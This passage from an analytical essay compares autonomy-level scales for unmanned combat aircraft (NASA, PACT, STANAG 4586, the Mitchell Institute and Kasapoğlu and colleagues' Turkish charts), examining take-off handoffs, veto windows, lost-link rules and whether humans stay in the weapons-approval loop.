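For an unmanned combat aircraft, the nearest equivalent to a pad abort is abandoning take-off after an engine fault. These levels are illustrative, and the questionnaire might produce different ones.

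Level 4 seems adequate for Observe, the first stage. The computer shows the UAV pilot all the engine readings and highlights the one that is wrong. Level 6 makes sense for Orient because the computer can quickly predict whether the aircraft will stop on the remaining runway or could still fly with reduced thrust. Decide could also be at level 6, with the computer ranking "stop" above "continue" and showing why.

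The Act level is harder to choose because it depends on speed. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study by the office of its chief scientist and not a statement of official policy, puts the delay in controlling a remote vehicle at up to two seconds or more. At 70 metres per second, a plausible speed late in the take-off roll, the aircraft would travel 140 metres in two seconds, before counting the pilot's reaction time. Consent at Act 3 could work at the start of the roll, when the aircraft is moving slowly and has the whole runway ahead, but not near the last point at which it can stop. A five-second veto window would be worse there, since the aircraft would travel 350 metres before braking.

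Act 6 avoids the wait because the aircraft brakes at once, informs the pilot and allows an override. But a pilot who overrides the braking late in the takeoff roll has to accelerate again with less runway and a suspect engine. Above some speed, it is probably safer not to allow an override, which is Act 8.

Even this narrow function may need Act 3, then 6, then 8 within half a minute, so a scale that gives each function its own level must also specify when in the flight each level applies.

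### PACT: authority task by task

NASA's tool helps designers set a level years before a flight. PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) leaves more of the choice to the pilot. British defence researchers developed it around 2000 for the Cognitive Cockpit, a project on computer aids for fast-jet pilots. Each task gets one of six levels.

| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
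|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under command | Nothing | Has full authority |
| 1 | At call | Advises if asked | Has full authority |
| 2 | Advisory | Offers advice | Accepts the advice or ignores it |
| 3 | In support | Advises and, if authorised, acts | Gives or withholds consent |
| 4 | Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Has a veto |
| 5 | Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |

A pilot might put jamming at level 5, route changes at 3 and weapon release at 0. These settings work like a contract, because the pilot knows in advance what the computer may do without asking. The pilot can keep a set of defaults, choose different settings while planning the flight, or change them in the air. The computer can also change them under rules the pilot has accepted. Such a rule might move route changes from level 3 to level 4 when the pilot is overloaded, so that the computer no longer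 needs the pilot's consent to change the route but the pilot can still veto the change.

PACT has no equivalent of NASA's Act 8, because the pilot can interrupt the machine even at PACT's top level. The same number also means different things on different scales. At level 5 on Sheridan's scale, the machine acts only if the human consents. At level 5 in NASA's Act column, the human has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 5 in PACT, the machine acts automatically but the pilot can interrupt it.

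QinetiQ, a British defence research company, later applied PACT to unmanned aircraft, in a system that let one pilot direct several of them. Moving the pilot out of the aircraft changes what the levels guarantee, because a remote pilot needs a working link to revoke an action that a pilot on board could revoke with a switch. PACT also assumes a single pilot, so if an aircraft has both a UAV pilot and a mission leader, the contract must specify which of them may authorise each task.

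### STANAG 4586: what a control station may do

A different kind of scale deals with which people have control. STANAG 4586 is a NATO standard intended to let one country's control station work with another's unmanned aircraft. It sets five levels of interoperability:

1. The station receives sensor data from the aircraft indirectly, through someone else.
2. It receives the data directly from the aircraft.
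3. It also controls the payload, such as a camera.
4. It controls the aircraft in flight, but not launch and recovery.
5. It controls launch and recovery.

These levels closely resemble those of the Tactical Control System in the Pentagon's 2002 roadmap. They do not measure how much the machine does. A station at level 4 might steer the aircraft continuously or send it one new waypoint an hour. Even if the aircraft taxied, took off and landed by itself, the station supervising it would still need level 5.

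A separate level for launch and recovery suits remote-split operations, in which the launch crew needs level 5 but the mission crew needs only level 4. The mission crew then depends on the launch and recovery station in a way that no automation scale would reveal, because it may have complete control of a healthy aircraft and still be unable to land it. If that station goes offline, another station with level 5 has to take over, or the aircraft has to land itself.

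If the payload includes missiles, one station could be responsible for them while another flies the aircraft. Each station might have the right level for its job, but the levels alone don't determine which order takes priority if one station orders an attack and the other orders a return to base. A full description of an unmanned combat aircraft therefore needs at least two entries for each function, one for what the machine may do and one for which station supervises it.

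### The Mitchell Institute's three categories

The Mitchell Institute designed its 2022 framework for the Air Force's planned unmanned wingmen. It divides the work by job, following the way combat pilots organise their own tasks, and has three categories:

- Core covers ordinary flying. Its first part, Aviate, controls the aircraft itself, and its second, Navigate, determines where the aircraft goes, including formation flying and avoiding collisions.
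- Mission covers sensors, weapons and tactics.
- Teaming covers sharing information and coordinating with other aircraft.

Each category gets a level from 1 to 5: low automation, partial automation, full automation, semi-autonomous and autonomous. The institute took the idea of levels from SAE's scale for cars and does not claim to have written a specification or a standard.

The main threshold lies between levels 3 and 4, where most of the decision-making moves from human to machine. A level 3 system works within narrow limits, gives the same output for the same input and performs tasks in the order a human has set. A level 4 system handles a wider range of conditions, may respond differently to the same input and decides how and in what order to do its tasks, some of which it may leave out.

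The institute's example is an interception in which an unmanned aircraft flies to one side of an enemy to leave room to turn in behind it. If the enemy turns towards the aircraft early, the geometry no longer fits the programmed manoeuvre. A level 3 aircraft flies straight on and gives its opponent the advantage, while a level 4 aircraft starts its turn sooner, climbs or dives to gain room, or changes tactics.

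Level 5 adds the ability to work out a response to surprises, such as an engine failure combined with a threat that the system cannot identify, where a level 4 aircraft would follow a checklist or need human help. The institute says that humans keep control at level 5 because the aircraft can propose its response to the flight lead for approval. In NASA's terms, that is a high Decide level with Act 3. The institute's levels measure how adaptable the aircraft is, and even the highest one does not specify whether the aircraft waits for the flight lead's answer.

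The framework works best on the institute's own example, the "missile truck", an unmanned aircraft that carries extra missiles for a crewed fighter.

| Category | What the missile truck must do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Core, Aviate | Fly every phase from take-off to landing without direct control by a remote pilot or the flight lead | At least 3, ideally 5 |
| Core, Navigate | Hold formation without hitting the ground or another aircraft, and perhaps evade threats | 3 to 5 |
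| Mission | Fire the weapon that the flight lead selects, at the chosen target, when ordered | At least 1 to 3 |
| Teaming | Exchange data with the flight lead | At least 2 |

Separate levels let the Air Force buy the missile truck in stages. The institute suggests accepting level 3 flying first, because level 5 may be beyond current technology, and adding autonomy through upgrades. It also suggests that level 4 navigation might be quicker to develop than level 3, since training a machine-learning system can take less time than writing a rule for every case. Approval may not be quicker, though, because a system that can respond differently to the same input is harder to test.

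The framework is much less specific about handoffs. The missile truck might take off with the formation, or it might already be circling somewhere when its flight lead arrives. On the way home it follows the lead, then circles near the airfield until it is cleared to land. If it still has fuel and weapons, it might instead wait in the air for a new flight lead. Someone has to be responsible for it during each wait, but no level specifies who. The phrase "without direct control" also leaves unclear whether anyone can stop the take-off.

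The Mission category has the same fault as a whole-aircraft scale, though to a lesser degree, because it gives sensors and weapons a single level. An aircraft that searches for targets by itself but needs consent to fire therefore has no obvious Mission level. At the high end of Teaming, the institute describes a wingman that "takes its own shots", but elsewhere it says humans will consent to any use of weapons. Both statements can hold only if a separate consent rule applies at every level, so weapon release would be better as its own category.

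### Changing levels during a flight

The U.S. Air Force study of 2015 bases its goal of flexible autonomy on the view that no autonomous system will work perfectly in every situation. It lists six common levels:

1. Fully manual: a human does everything.
2. Implementation aiding: the human decides and the system carries out the task.
3. Situation awareness support: the system combines data into a picture of what is happening.
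4. Decision aiding: the system lists and ranks options.
5. Supervisory control: the system runs the function while a human sets goals and can intervene.
6. Full autonomy: the system runs the function and no human can intervene.

The study predicts that people will choose higher levels when they trust the system in the current situation, can check its work as it happens and face less serious consequences if it fails. For example, a UAV pilot might let the aircraft choose its own route over an empty sea but take back control of the route near civilian traffic. A need for speed or a system that is easy to understand can also justify a higher level.

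Normally the human should change the level, partly because people who choose it themselves stay more aware of what is going on. The study allows exceptions when the person is unconscious or out of contact, when there is no time to respond to an incoming missile, or when a collision is imminent. In these cases it calls for a manual override and a clear display of what the system is doing.

Its own example of full autonomy does not fit this advice well. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 takes control at the last possible instant, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot with the wings level. The study classifies the system among those that allow no intervention, yet it recommends an override for cases that include terrain collisions. These options are Act 8 and Act 6 on NASA's scale, and a designer would have to choose between them before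 writing the software.

Another difficulty with changing levels in flight is that the crew must always know which level is active. The study notes that even highly trained pilots have not fully understood all the modes of their automated flight systems. It gives the example of a pilot who wants to break off a landing and go around while the automation is still carrying out the landing, so that both are working correctly but towards different goals. It recommends having as few modes as possible, displaying the active one prominently and keeping the system's behaviour consistent between them.

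This advice is hard to follow when each function has its own level. An aircraft with four functions and six possible levels for each has 1,296 combinations, too many for any crew to train for. Designers could allow only a few combinations, such as one each for take-off, transit and attack. The crew would then have far less to keep track of, but would lose some of the flexibility that justified changing levels.

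A remote crew's display also shows the level the aircraft last reported, which may be out of date. Suppose the UAV pilot orders a change from consent to a ten-second veto window, and the link fails before the aircraft confirms it. The pilot may believe the aircraft is still waiting for approval when it is already counting down.

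## The Turkish charts for eleven functions, from take-off to weapons

Kasapoğlu and colleagues wrote eleven charts for an armed unmanned aircraft that flies, alone or in a swarm, in a formation led by a fighter pilot. Each chart covers one function and runs from level 0 (manual) to level 5 (full autonomy). Many entries also name the person who gives the order, which most of the scales above leave out. Kasapoğlu and colleagues also decided in advance that if the link fails while the aircraft is counting down to an attack, the countdown stops.

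The paper, whose English title is *A Research On Determining The Autonomy Levels Necessary For Managing Combatant UAVs* (2024), appeared in EMO Bilimsel Dergi, a journal of Turkey's Chamber of Electrical Engineers. Its charts rest on expert opinion. The authors don't explain who the experts were or how they settled disagreements, but three of the six authors had each spent at least 25 years as non-commissioned officers in the Turkish Air Force. They report no simulator or flight tests, and they could not have learned from flights of ANKA III, their own company's jet-powered unmanned combat aircraft. The journal accepted the paper on 7 December 2023, and the aircraft first flew three weeks later, according to Kabakcı (2026) in *KAAN ve ANKA III, TEKNOFEST’te ilk kez sergilendi*. In a closing note, the authors present the content as their own interpretation and not the view of any institution,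 so the charts are neither company policy nor Turkish military doctrine.

The Turkish team thought that earlier scales either no longer suited the aircraft now in development or focused too much on removing people. They wanted a crew to be able to set different levels for different functions. In their example, a swarm hunts targets that it must strike quickly. Flight and obstacle avoidance are at level 5, but the user limits image analysis to level 3, so people still work out what the cameras have found.

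The table paraphrases the middle and top of each chart.

| Function | What the machine does at level 3 | What the machine does at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making and resources | Ranks risks across the mission and proposes solutions; the crew can delegate decisions to it | Decides in all situations, including unforeseen ones |
| Flight | Flies after lift-off | Flies the whole sortie |
| Sensors and obstacle avoidance | Announces an action, waits, then acts | Senses and avoids obstacles by itself |
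| Radar | Picks frequency and mode; a controller decides where to concentrate the radar | Directs the radar and sends other aircraft to engage |
| Electronic warfare | Releases flares and decoys; people decide on jamming | Proposes an electronic attack, waits, then carries it out |
| Emission control | Decides which antennas transmit and which go quiet | Chooses all tactics for staying hard to detect |
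| Communications | Runs the network around one central aircraft | Runs the network by itself |
| Swarm movement | Waits for instructions, then follows the central aircraft | Chooses how the swarm organises itself |
| Friend-or-foe identification | Identifies contacts and informs the formation | Does the whole job |
| Image analysis | Finds targets; people analyse them | Identifies targets and estimates collateral damage |
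| Weapons | Chooses the munition, fires with the mission leader's approval | Announces an attack, waits, then carries it out |

Level 3 means different things for different functions. The machine needs approval to fire, but it can use decoys without asking and can avoid an obstacle unless someone objects in time. Some charts also have fewer than six distinct levels. Levels 0 and 1 are identical for weapons and for communications, and levels 4 and 5 are identical for friend-or-foe identification. The six levels seem to have been chosen first, following the scale for cars, and the functions fitted to them afterwards.

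### Two handoff points at take-off

The flight chart has the clearest handoff points.

| Level | UAV pilot | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flies the whole sortie | Does nothing |
| 1 | Flies the whole sortie | Passes on warnings from the sensors |
| 2 | Stays in charge throughout | Flies some phases as instructed |
| 3 | Keeps manual control until the wheels leave the ground; may fly parts of the mission | Flies after lift-off |
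| 4 | Keeps manual control as far as the runway threshold | Flies from there on |
| 5 | Can take control under certain conditions | Flies the whole sortie |

At levels 3 and 4, the crew check the health of the aircraft's systems and hand them to the machine one after another until it is ready for an autonomous take-off. This is sensible because the crew can find a fault before the machine depends on the faulty part. But the chart doesn't specify which systems to hand over, in what order, or what to do if a check fails. During the handover, the pilot may be steering while the machine already controls the engine. If something goes wrong then, the pilot has to know at once which of them controls the brakes.

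Level 3 is confusing because it describes preparations for an autonomous take-off, yet the pilot keeps manual control until lift-off, by which point most people would say the pilot has done the take-off. The description may mean that the machine takes over for the initial climb, or that the pilot supervises while software steers, since the Turkish verb can mean "manage" as well as "control". The sentence about preparing an autonomous take-off may also be an editing slip, because it appears word for word at level 4, where it makes sense. A slip seems most likely, but an engineer could build quite different aircraft from the other two readings, because the pilot must keep the aircraft straight in a crosswind under the first but only watches software do it under the second.

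Level 3 gives the machine less work than level 4, but its handoff is harder because it happens at lift-off instead of at the runway threshold. At the threshold, the aircraft is stationary or moving slowly, so if the machine does not take control properly, the pilot can keep the aircraft on the ground and try again. At lift-off, the aircraft is low, not much above its minimum flying speed, and probably has too little runway left to stop, so the pilot has perhaps a second or two to notice a failed handoff and carry on flying.

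The flight chart doesn't specify who may decide to abandon the take-off at level 4. The answer may come from the decision-making chart, which a crew could set to a different level. Suppose flight is at level 4 and decision-making is at level 3. Halfway down the runway, the software detects an engine fault and proposes to brake. Unless the crew have already delegated this type of decision, they have to choose the solution while the aircraft keeps using up runway. With flight still at level 4 but decision-making at level 5, the machine could brake immediately.

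The charts cover landing in even less detail. They include it in the flight function, but at levels 3 and 4 they give no landing equivalent of the threshold or lift-off. The machine presumably lands the aircraft at level 4. At level 3 the pilot may fly some phases manually, which might include the approach, and the pilot and machine would then need an agreed point for handing control back.

### Taking control back

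The flight chart has an override clause only at level 5, where the mission leader or the UAV pilot may take partial or full control when necessary, in coordination and provided that flight safety has priority. A pilot presumably has at least as much power to step in at level 4, but the chart does not cover this.

The safety condition could be an instruction to the pilot, who must make sure that taking control won't endanger the aircraft before doing so. Or it could describe a software lock that refuses or delays an unsafe takeover. Suppose the UAV pilot orders a sharp left turn to keep the aircraft out of closed airspace, but the software calculates that the turn would pass too close to another aircraft. If the condition is an instruction, the aircraft turns and the pilot is responsible for the result, whereas a lock would override the pilot and keep the aircraft on course.

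"In coordination" has a similar problem. It probably means that the mission leader and the UAV pilot should agree before either takes over, which is good practice when they have time to talk. But under the clause, neither has the authority to decide if they disagree. The mission leader might want the aircraft to stay and protect the formation, while the pilot wants to bring it home because its engine is failing. The mission commander, who runs the whole operation, could settle the dispute if there were time, but the commander isn't mentioned in the clause.

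Exyn Technologies, a drone-autonomy company, wrote a more explicit rule. Kasapoğlu and colleagues cite the company's white paper, *Defining Levels of Aerial Autonomy*, and take from it their distinction between autonomy and automation. Exyn's levels follow the scale for cars. *The Challenges of Building Truly Robust Robotic Autonomy*, by Kumar, Derenick and colleagues, gives the 2024 version, in which the operator does some or all of the flying at levels 0 to 2. At level 3 the software does all of it, but only in conditions it was designed for and with an operator ready to take over on request. At level 4 the drone no longer needs an operator on standby, and at level 5 it can fly without one in any environment.

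For levels 1 to 3, Kumar and colleagues require the software to give up control immediately when the operator asks. At levels 4 and 5 it "may delay" until the aircraft has reached a safe state or the operator is actually flying it. The delay avoids a gap in which neither the software nor the operator is in control, but it also means the operator cannot always take over at once, and Kumar and colleagues set no limit on how long it can last. Their safe state could be a hover at a safe spot, which suits the small multi-rotor drones that Exyn mainly builds. A jet cannot hover, so a combat aircraft would need another safe state, such as circling at a safe height.

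Under their rule, the operator at least knows that a delay is possible, whereas the Turkish wording might leave a pilot to discover the lock only when trying to take control.

Kasapoğlu and colleagues also adapted Exyn's list of what a truly autonomous aircraft must do. Exyn's drone must put people's safety first, even if it has to sacrifice itself. The Turkish list limits this duty to friendly forces and civilians, and adds a requirement that Kasapoğlu and colleagues call the most important, that the machine obey the mission leader. These duties conflict if the leader orders an attack that would endanger civilians. Kasapoğlu and colleagues require the machine to follow the rules of engagement, which define when forces may use weapons, but they don't explain whether it should refuse a human order that breaks them.

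### When obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot

At level 4 of the obstacle-avoidance chart, the machine makes the manoeuvres needed for flight safety even when it does not hold the flight function. A pilot flying manually at level 0 of the flight chart might therefore lose control to the machine for a few seconds because the aircraft has detected a mast. This provision requires no coordination, unlike the override clause in the flight chart.

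The arrangement makes sense for a remote pilot, who sees the camera picture with a delay and may not see a crossing aircraft at all. But the same level 4 entry has the UAV pilot and payload operator directing the process through instructions, so the pilot might order the machine to stop its manoeuvre, and it isn't clear whether the machine has to obey. The charts repeatedly put flight safety first, which settles the easy case of a pilot flying towards a hill, but not a case where pilot and machine both have a safety reason for what they are doing.

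That could easily happen with a false alarm. Kumar and colleagues split level 4 into three steps according to how well the drone interprets obstacles. A drone at 4A can avoid them, while one at 4B can also recognise that an obstacle is only dust and fly through it. At 4C it can change its mission in response to what it detects, for example by pausing a search to bring medical help to a survivor. The difference between 4A and 4B matters a lot for overrides, because if a machine that cannot recognise dust swerves to avoid it during an approach to land, the pilot may be right to override the machine.

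Exyn (2021) claimed level 4A for its drones. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exyn Brings Level 4 Autonomy to Drones*, the operator marks out a volume and the drone maps it without further help, even beyond radio range. Jason Derenick, Exyn's chief technology officer, told The Robot Report that he did not expect to see level 5 in his lifetime. He was discussing unarmed drones. The top Turkish decision-making level also covers unforeseen situations, but in combat, so it is probably at least as far off as Exyn's level 5.

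The charts don't specify a tie-break between pilot and machine. A workable one would let the machine manoeuvre first, because it reacts faster, and give the pilot a single control to cancel the manoeuvre. The designers would have to accept that pilots will sometimes cancel a correct manoeuvre.

### The silence period

Kasapoğlu and colleagues use "silence period" to mean a veto window like the one at Sheridan's sixth level. They reason that crews work out most situations and responses on the ground during mission planning, so if the planning is good, the mission leader should rarely need to change the machine's decisions. Objecting to the occasional bad decision is then simpler than sending the machine detailed instructions every time.

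The idea appears in seven of the eleven charts, counting the one for decision-making, which includes the same kind of wait but doesn't use the name.

| Function and level | What the machine wants to do | Who can answer | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making, 4 | Deal with a risk to the mission | UAV crew | It chooses the safest solution |
| Obstacle avoidance, 3 | Change its sensor use or avoid an obstacle | UAV crew | It does what it announced |
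| Radar, 5 | Retreat from a dangerous area | Mission leader | It retreats |
| Electronic warfare, 4 | Sacrifice part of the swarm to defeat a threat | Mission leader | It sacrifices those aircraft |
| Electronic warfare, 5 | Make an electronic attack | Mission leader | It attacks |
| Emission control, 4 | Adopt a formation that is harder to detect | UAV pilot | It changes formation |
| Swarm movement, 3 and 4 | Fly with the swarm | UAV crew | The chart doesn't specify |
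| Weapons, 4 | Protect friendly forces, the swarm or itself with a weapon | Mission leader | It fires |
| Weapons, 5 | Use a weapon for any purpose | Mission leader | It fires |

The decision-making chart has the most cautious rule for when the crew do not reply. The machine must choose the safest available solution, even if it might otherwise choose another. Kumar and colleagues have a similar rule at their levels 4 and 5, where a drone that gets no answer to its request for help enters a safe state. In the weapons chart, by contrast, the machine carries out the announced attack if the crew do not reply.

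Taken literally, the electronic-warfare chart makes the aircraft slower to protect itself at level 5 than at level 4. At level 4 the machine may immediately answer a threat to itself or the swarm with an electronic attack, such as jamming an enemy radar. At level 5 it presents its attack to the operator and waits for the mission leader's instructions, with no exception for self-defence. The authors probably meant level 5 to add other targets while keeping the immediate response from level 4. Even then, the immediate response fits badly with their account of the silence period. They count jamming as a use of weapons and want the mission leader to be able to approve or reject every such use easily, but an immediate response leaves no time to reject it.

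For weapons at level 5, mission planners on the ground set the length of the wait. The other charts specify neither the length nor who chooses it. None of the charts has a minimum, so a planner could set one second and still comply.

### What happens when the link fails

Unless a chart specifies otherwise, the silence period does not apply during communication problems, so the crew's silence does not count as permission. The mission is treated as cancelled until the link works again and the mission leader has given new instructions. The weapons chart repeats the rule at levels 4 and 5. The rule removes the most obvious danger of a veto window, which is that an attack goes ahead because the veto could not reach the aircraft.

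The rule works only if the aircraft can detect the failure. Suppose the mission leader receives the announcement and answers "no", but jamming blocks the reply. If the aircraft still picks up some other signal from the fighter, it may register a working link and no objection. One remedy, which the paper does not include, would be to start the countdown only after the fighter confirms that the announcement has arrived, and to cancel the attack if the regular confirmations stop.

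Emission control creates another problem. At level 3 of that chart, the machine decides which systems stop transmitting and for how long, so that the enemy cannot detect the aircraft's signals. If it turned off the transmitter that carries its announcements, the mission leader would not know that a countdown had started. Pilots also limit their own transmissions near an enemy, so a mission leader who stays off the radio to avoid detection could permit an attack without meaning to. Treating deliberate radio silence like a broken link would be safer, but the aircraft could then never use the silence period when a stealthy formation most needs to stay quiet.

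The rule also affects functions that keep the aircraft safe. At level 3 of obstacle avoidance, the machine may manoeuvre only after waiting for the crew. If the link fails and the silence period no longer applies, the rule, read strictly, gives the aircraft no permission to avoid a hill. This is surely unintended, and a person or machine must still fly the aircraft home after a cancelled mission. A better rule would suspend the silence period for attacks but allow avoidance manoeuvres immediately.

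### How much waiting costs in obstacle avoidance

Even with a perfect link, an aircraft covers distance while it waits. Kabakcı gives ANKA III a speed of Mach 0.7, roughly 210 metres per second at altitude. Two aircraft approaching head-on at that speed close at 420 metres per second. If, for illustration, the sensors detect the other aircraft at 8 kilometres, the collision is 19 seconds away.

With a ten-second silence period, the gap shrinks by 4.2 kilometres before the aircraft begins to turn, leaving 3.8 kilometres and 9 seconds. The sideways distance from a turn grows much faster than the time spent turning. At 45 degrees of bank, an immediate turn would carry the aircraft about 1.7 kilometres off its original line in 19 seconds, but a turn begun after the silence period would carry it only about 400 metres in the remaining 9 seconds. That might be enough, although the calculation ignores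 the time needed to roll into the turn, and the other aircraft might turn the same way.

If the sensors detect the other aircraft at 4 kilometres instead, the two would collide after 9.5 seconds. The silence period would not have ended, so an aircraft following the chart would still be waiting for instructions.

The aircraft has more time to react at lower speeds. Army Recognition's *Türkiye Positions ANKA III Stealth Combat Drone for Production* gives a cruising speed of around 250 knots, or about 130 metres per second. Assuming the aircraft detects a hillside 3 kilometres ahead, it would have 23 seconds before reaching it. After a ten-second wait, it would have 13 seconds and 1.7 kilometres left, which is tight but probably enough to climb.

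The longest safe wait is therefore the detection range divided by the closing speed, minus the time the manoeuvre needs. If the manoeuvre takes 5 seconds, the system in the head-on case can wait up to 14 seconds when it detects the obstacle at 8 kilometres, but less than 5 seconds when it detects it at 4 kilometres. No fixed period suits both cases. A context-dependent window, which NASA's scale provides for, could shrink as the obstacle gets closer, but a human veto is of very little use when the window is below a few seconds, so going straight to level 4 makes more sense for collisions. Level 3 might still suit slower decisions in the same chart, such as which sensor should search which area.

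### Does the human stay in the weapons loop?

Kasapoğlu and colleagues want a human to stay in the approval process for weapon use even at the highest autonomy level. They recommend that the rules of engagement incorporate a standard with a legal basis. They also want planners to define the machine's authority over weapons clearly before each mission and load that definition into the aircraft's mission files. In their view, people remain responsible however much work the machine takes over.

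The weapons chart is consistent with this promise at levels 2 and 3. The machine proposes or chooses the munition, but it cannot fire until the mission leader approves, even if the leader is busy.

At level 4, the machine still needs the leader's instruction to attack planned targets and targets of opportunity. If it must use a weapon to protect friendly forces, the swarm or itself, it announces the attack and fires when the silence period ends. A good argument for this division is that incoming threats leave little time. If approval were always required, a crewed fighter could be lost because its pilot was too busy to answer. Attacks on planned targets can usually wait.

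But at level 4 the machine appears to decide which category an attack belongs in. An enemy air-defence battery might be a target of opportunity when its radar is off and a threat to friendly forces when the radar comes on. If the machine reclassifies the battery, the leader's silence counts as permission instead of refusal. Including the aircraft's own survival is also questionable. Its fuel and missiles may be valuable, but losing an unmanned aircraft is a much weaker reason to fire without approval than losing a pilot.

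At level 5 the silence period covers every use of weapons, so the human is on the loop and no longer in it. People still plan the mission, write the rules of engagement, set the length of the wait and decide whether to object. These are real controls, and the ban on firing after a lost link makes the arrangement stricter than a simple timer, but none of them requires a person to decide to make a particular attack. The paper's claim holds for approval up to level 3, partly at level 4, and at level 5 only if silence counts as approval.

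That assumption is weakest when the mission leader is busiest. Suppose four unmanned aircraft announce attacks within ten seconds while the leader is evading a missile. Even without the missile, the leader would have an average of only 2.5 seconds for each announcement. If the leader doesn't answer and all four attacks go ahead, the silence doesn't show that the leader approved them. By contrast, the American wingman plan described in Air & Space Forces Magazine requires human consent.

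The rules of engagement are the last safeguard at level 5, since the machine may not go outside them for any reason. The charts assume that the machine understands these rules at every level, including level 0. That is a big assumption, because such rules often require judgments about hostile intent or likely harm to civilians. The same paper warns that a trained target recogniser may struggle with high speeds, camouflage or scenes that differ from its training examples. It suggests having the machine classify targets and send the result to an operator for approval. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with a level at which the machine identifies the target and fires if nobody replies.

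### One sortie with mixed levels

In the charts, a high level for decision-making does not remove the limits on other functions. If decision-making is at level 5 and weapons are at a lower level, the weapons level determines who may authorise a shot. In a sortie against a mobile missile launcher, for example, decision-making is at 5; flight, obstacle avoidance and electronic warfare are at 4; and emission control, image analysis and weapons are at 3.

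The UAV pilot taxis the aircraft to the runway threshold, handing over systems as they pass their checks. The machine takes off. Because decision-making is at level 5, it can abort the take-off on its own if an engine fails. When another aircraft crosses its path on the way to the search area, it turns away immediately, without a silence period.

An enemy radar then begins to track the aircraft. Electronic warfare at level 4 lets the machine jam the radar straight away. The weapons level of 3 doesn't prevent this, even though jamming counts as a use of weapons in the paper, because jamming has its own chart. Emission control may be keeping the aircraft's antennas quiet at the same moment to avoid detection, which conflicts with jamming. Since each function has full authority within its own chart, the decision-making function presumably has to choose between them.

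The cameras find a vehicle that could be the launcher. At image analysis level 3, the machine can detect the vehicle, but the mission leader, the payload operator or staff in the operations centre must identify it. The machine may already have worked out a route and an attack plan, and it chooses a suitable missile. It then waits as long as necessary for the mission leader's approval, because its level 5 authority to make decisions doesn't let it approve its own shot.

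If the link fails at this point, the approval cannot arrive and the aircraft does not attack. Under the charts, the mission is cancelled until the mission leader can give new instructions. The charts don't specify whether the aircraft should circle or return to base. They also don't specify whether the UAV pilot may take over the attack through a separate link that still works, but the lost-link rule refers to the mission leader's instructions, which suggests that the pilot is not allowed to.

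Suppose the planners had set weapons to 5 and left everything else unchanged. Once people have identified the launcher, the machine announces the attack, starts a countdown, and fires if the mission leader stays silent. The example in the charts covers only decision-making and weapons, but the same logic should apply to image analysis, so a low level there should prevent the countdown from starting before someone has identified the vehicle.

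If image analysis is also at level 5, that protection disappears. The machine finds and identifies the launcher, estimates the collateral damage, selects the missile and fires unless the mission leader objects. Judging the weapons level therefore requires knowing the image-analysis level.

Eleven functions with six levels each produce more than 360 million combinations. Kasapoğlu and colleagues require planners to fix the weapons authority before a mission, which avoids confusion about the most dangerous setting. A list of forbidden combinations would help at least as much. It could rule out, for example, having weapons and image analysis both at level 5, or obstacle avoidance at level 3 in crowded airspace.

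### Follow-up work and use in Turkish programmes

The paper promised another study to find the highest level each function could safely use. That study would answer many of the questions above, but it doesn't seem to have come out. Other researchers have made little visible use of the charts. Koca, Bektaş Bircan and Gökdemir, in *The Era of Mission Partnership in Aerospace* (2025), cite the paper when discussing crewed and unmanned aircraft flying together, although their reference lists the wrong co-authors.

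The charts would most likely be used in practice on Turkish Aerospace's own wingman concept, Otonom Kol Uçucusu (OKU). TurDef's *TUSAŞ Prepares Turkish Loyal Wingman* describes an unmanned aircraft that supports a pilot and, if necessary, sacrifices itself to save them. Kasapoğlu and colleagues cite this article as evidence that suitable aircraft were beginning to appear in Turkey.

Avcı, who works for the same company, gives more detail on OKU in *Geleceğin Harekât Ortamında Otonom Sürü SİHA Konseptlerinin Stratejik Önemi* (2024), published in the same journal later that year. In his account, the pilot of a KAAN, Turkey's new fighter, assigns tasks to several ANKA III aircraft and commands them from safe airspace. The unmanned aircraft have different autonomy levels, which the charts are meant to describe, but Avcı doesn't cite the charts.

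Avcı then describes a future raid by eight fully autonomous aircraft on an enemy command centre. Two carry bombs, two protect the group, two attack air defences and two jam radars. One unmanned aircraft leads, assigns enemy fighters as targets and can order a second attack if the first fails. The scenario mentions neither approval for individual shots nor a silence period, so people have less say in it than at the top of the weapons chart. Avcı also argues for gradually removing the human factor, while Kasapoğlu and colleagues want to keep people in the approval process. Both papers carry a note that they do not represent an institution's views, so neither establishes what the company intends.

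The hardware has advanced faster than the published theory. Osborne's *Turkish Uncrewed Wingman Concepts Take Flight* reports that Turkish Aerospace has controlled an ANKA III from a Hürjet jet trainer in flight trials. Army Recognition's *Türkiye Unveils Autonomous Wingman Concept Linking Kaan Fighter with Anka III Drones* describes teaming with KAAN only in a digital exhibition display, where large screens show a KAAN and two ANKA IIIs leaving a hangar and attacking together. In October 2026, Milliyet's *Gök Vatan’ın yeni muhafızı ANKA-3! 10 saat aralıksız uçabilecek* still described ANKA III as in development and testing, and coordinated operations with KAAN as a goal. Turkish Aerospace may be using the charts internally, since their authors work there, but its public descriptions of OKU and ANKA III give no level for any function and no length for a silence period.

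## What official rules require at take-off, in flight and for weapons

The Turkish charts do not specify who may abandon an automatic take-off. Official rules specify this fairly precisely, but they fall into two separate sets, and an aircraft can comply with one while breaking the other. Airworthiness rules cover safe flight, particularly the risk of accidentally hitting another aircraft or people on the ground. Weapons rules cover the use of force and who decides what to attack.

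### Take-off and landing in NATO's airworthiness code

NATO's *STANAG 4671* sets design requirements for fixed-wing military unmanned aircraft that weigh between 150 and 20,000 kilograms and regularly share airspace with other traffic. It is adapted from European rules for small crewed aeroplanes. EverySpec's *NATO STANAG*, a catalogue of these standards, dates the first edition to September 2009. The successor to *STANAG 4671* is NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019).

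The 2009 edition defines autonomy broadly. Automatic and autonomous processes are both predefined, but the crew must start an automatic one, while an autonomous one needs no one to start it or step in. An aircraft that follows a stored route home after losing its link is therefore autonomous by NATO's definition, although it would be automated under the British doctrine quoted earlier.

At take-off, control passes to the software before the aircraft starts to roll. Once the crew engage the automatic mode, the software releases the brakes, steers along the runway, controls the engine, raises the nose and flies the climb. The crew watch from the control station, and their only piloting action is a manual abort. This matches level 4 of the Turkish flight chart. Level 3, where the pilot keeps manual control until lift-off, fits the code poorly because the code excludes aircraft that normally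 need a pilot to steer them directly with a stick and pedals.

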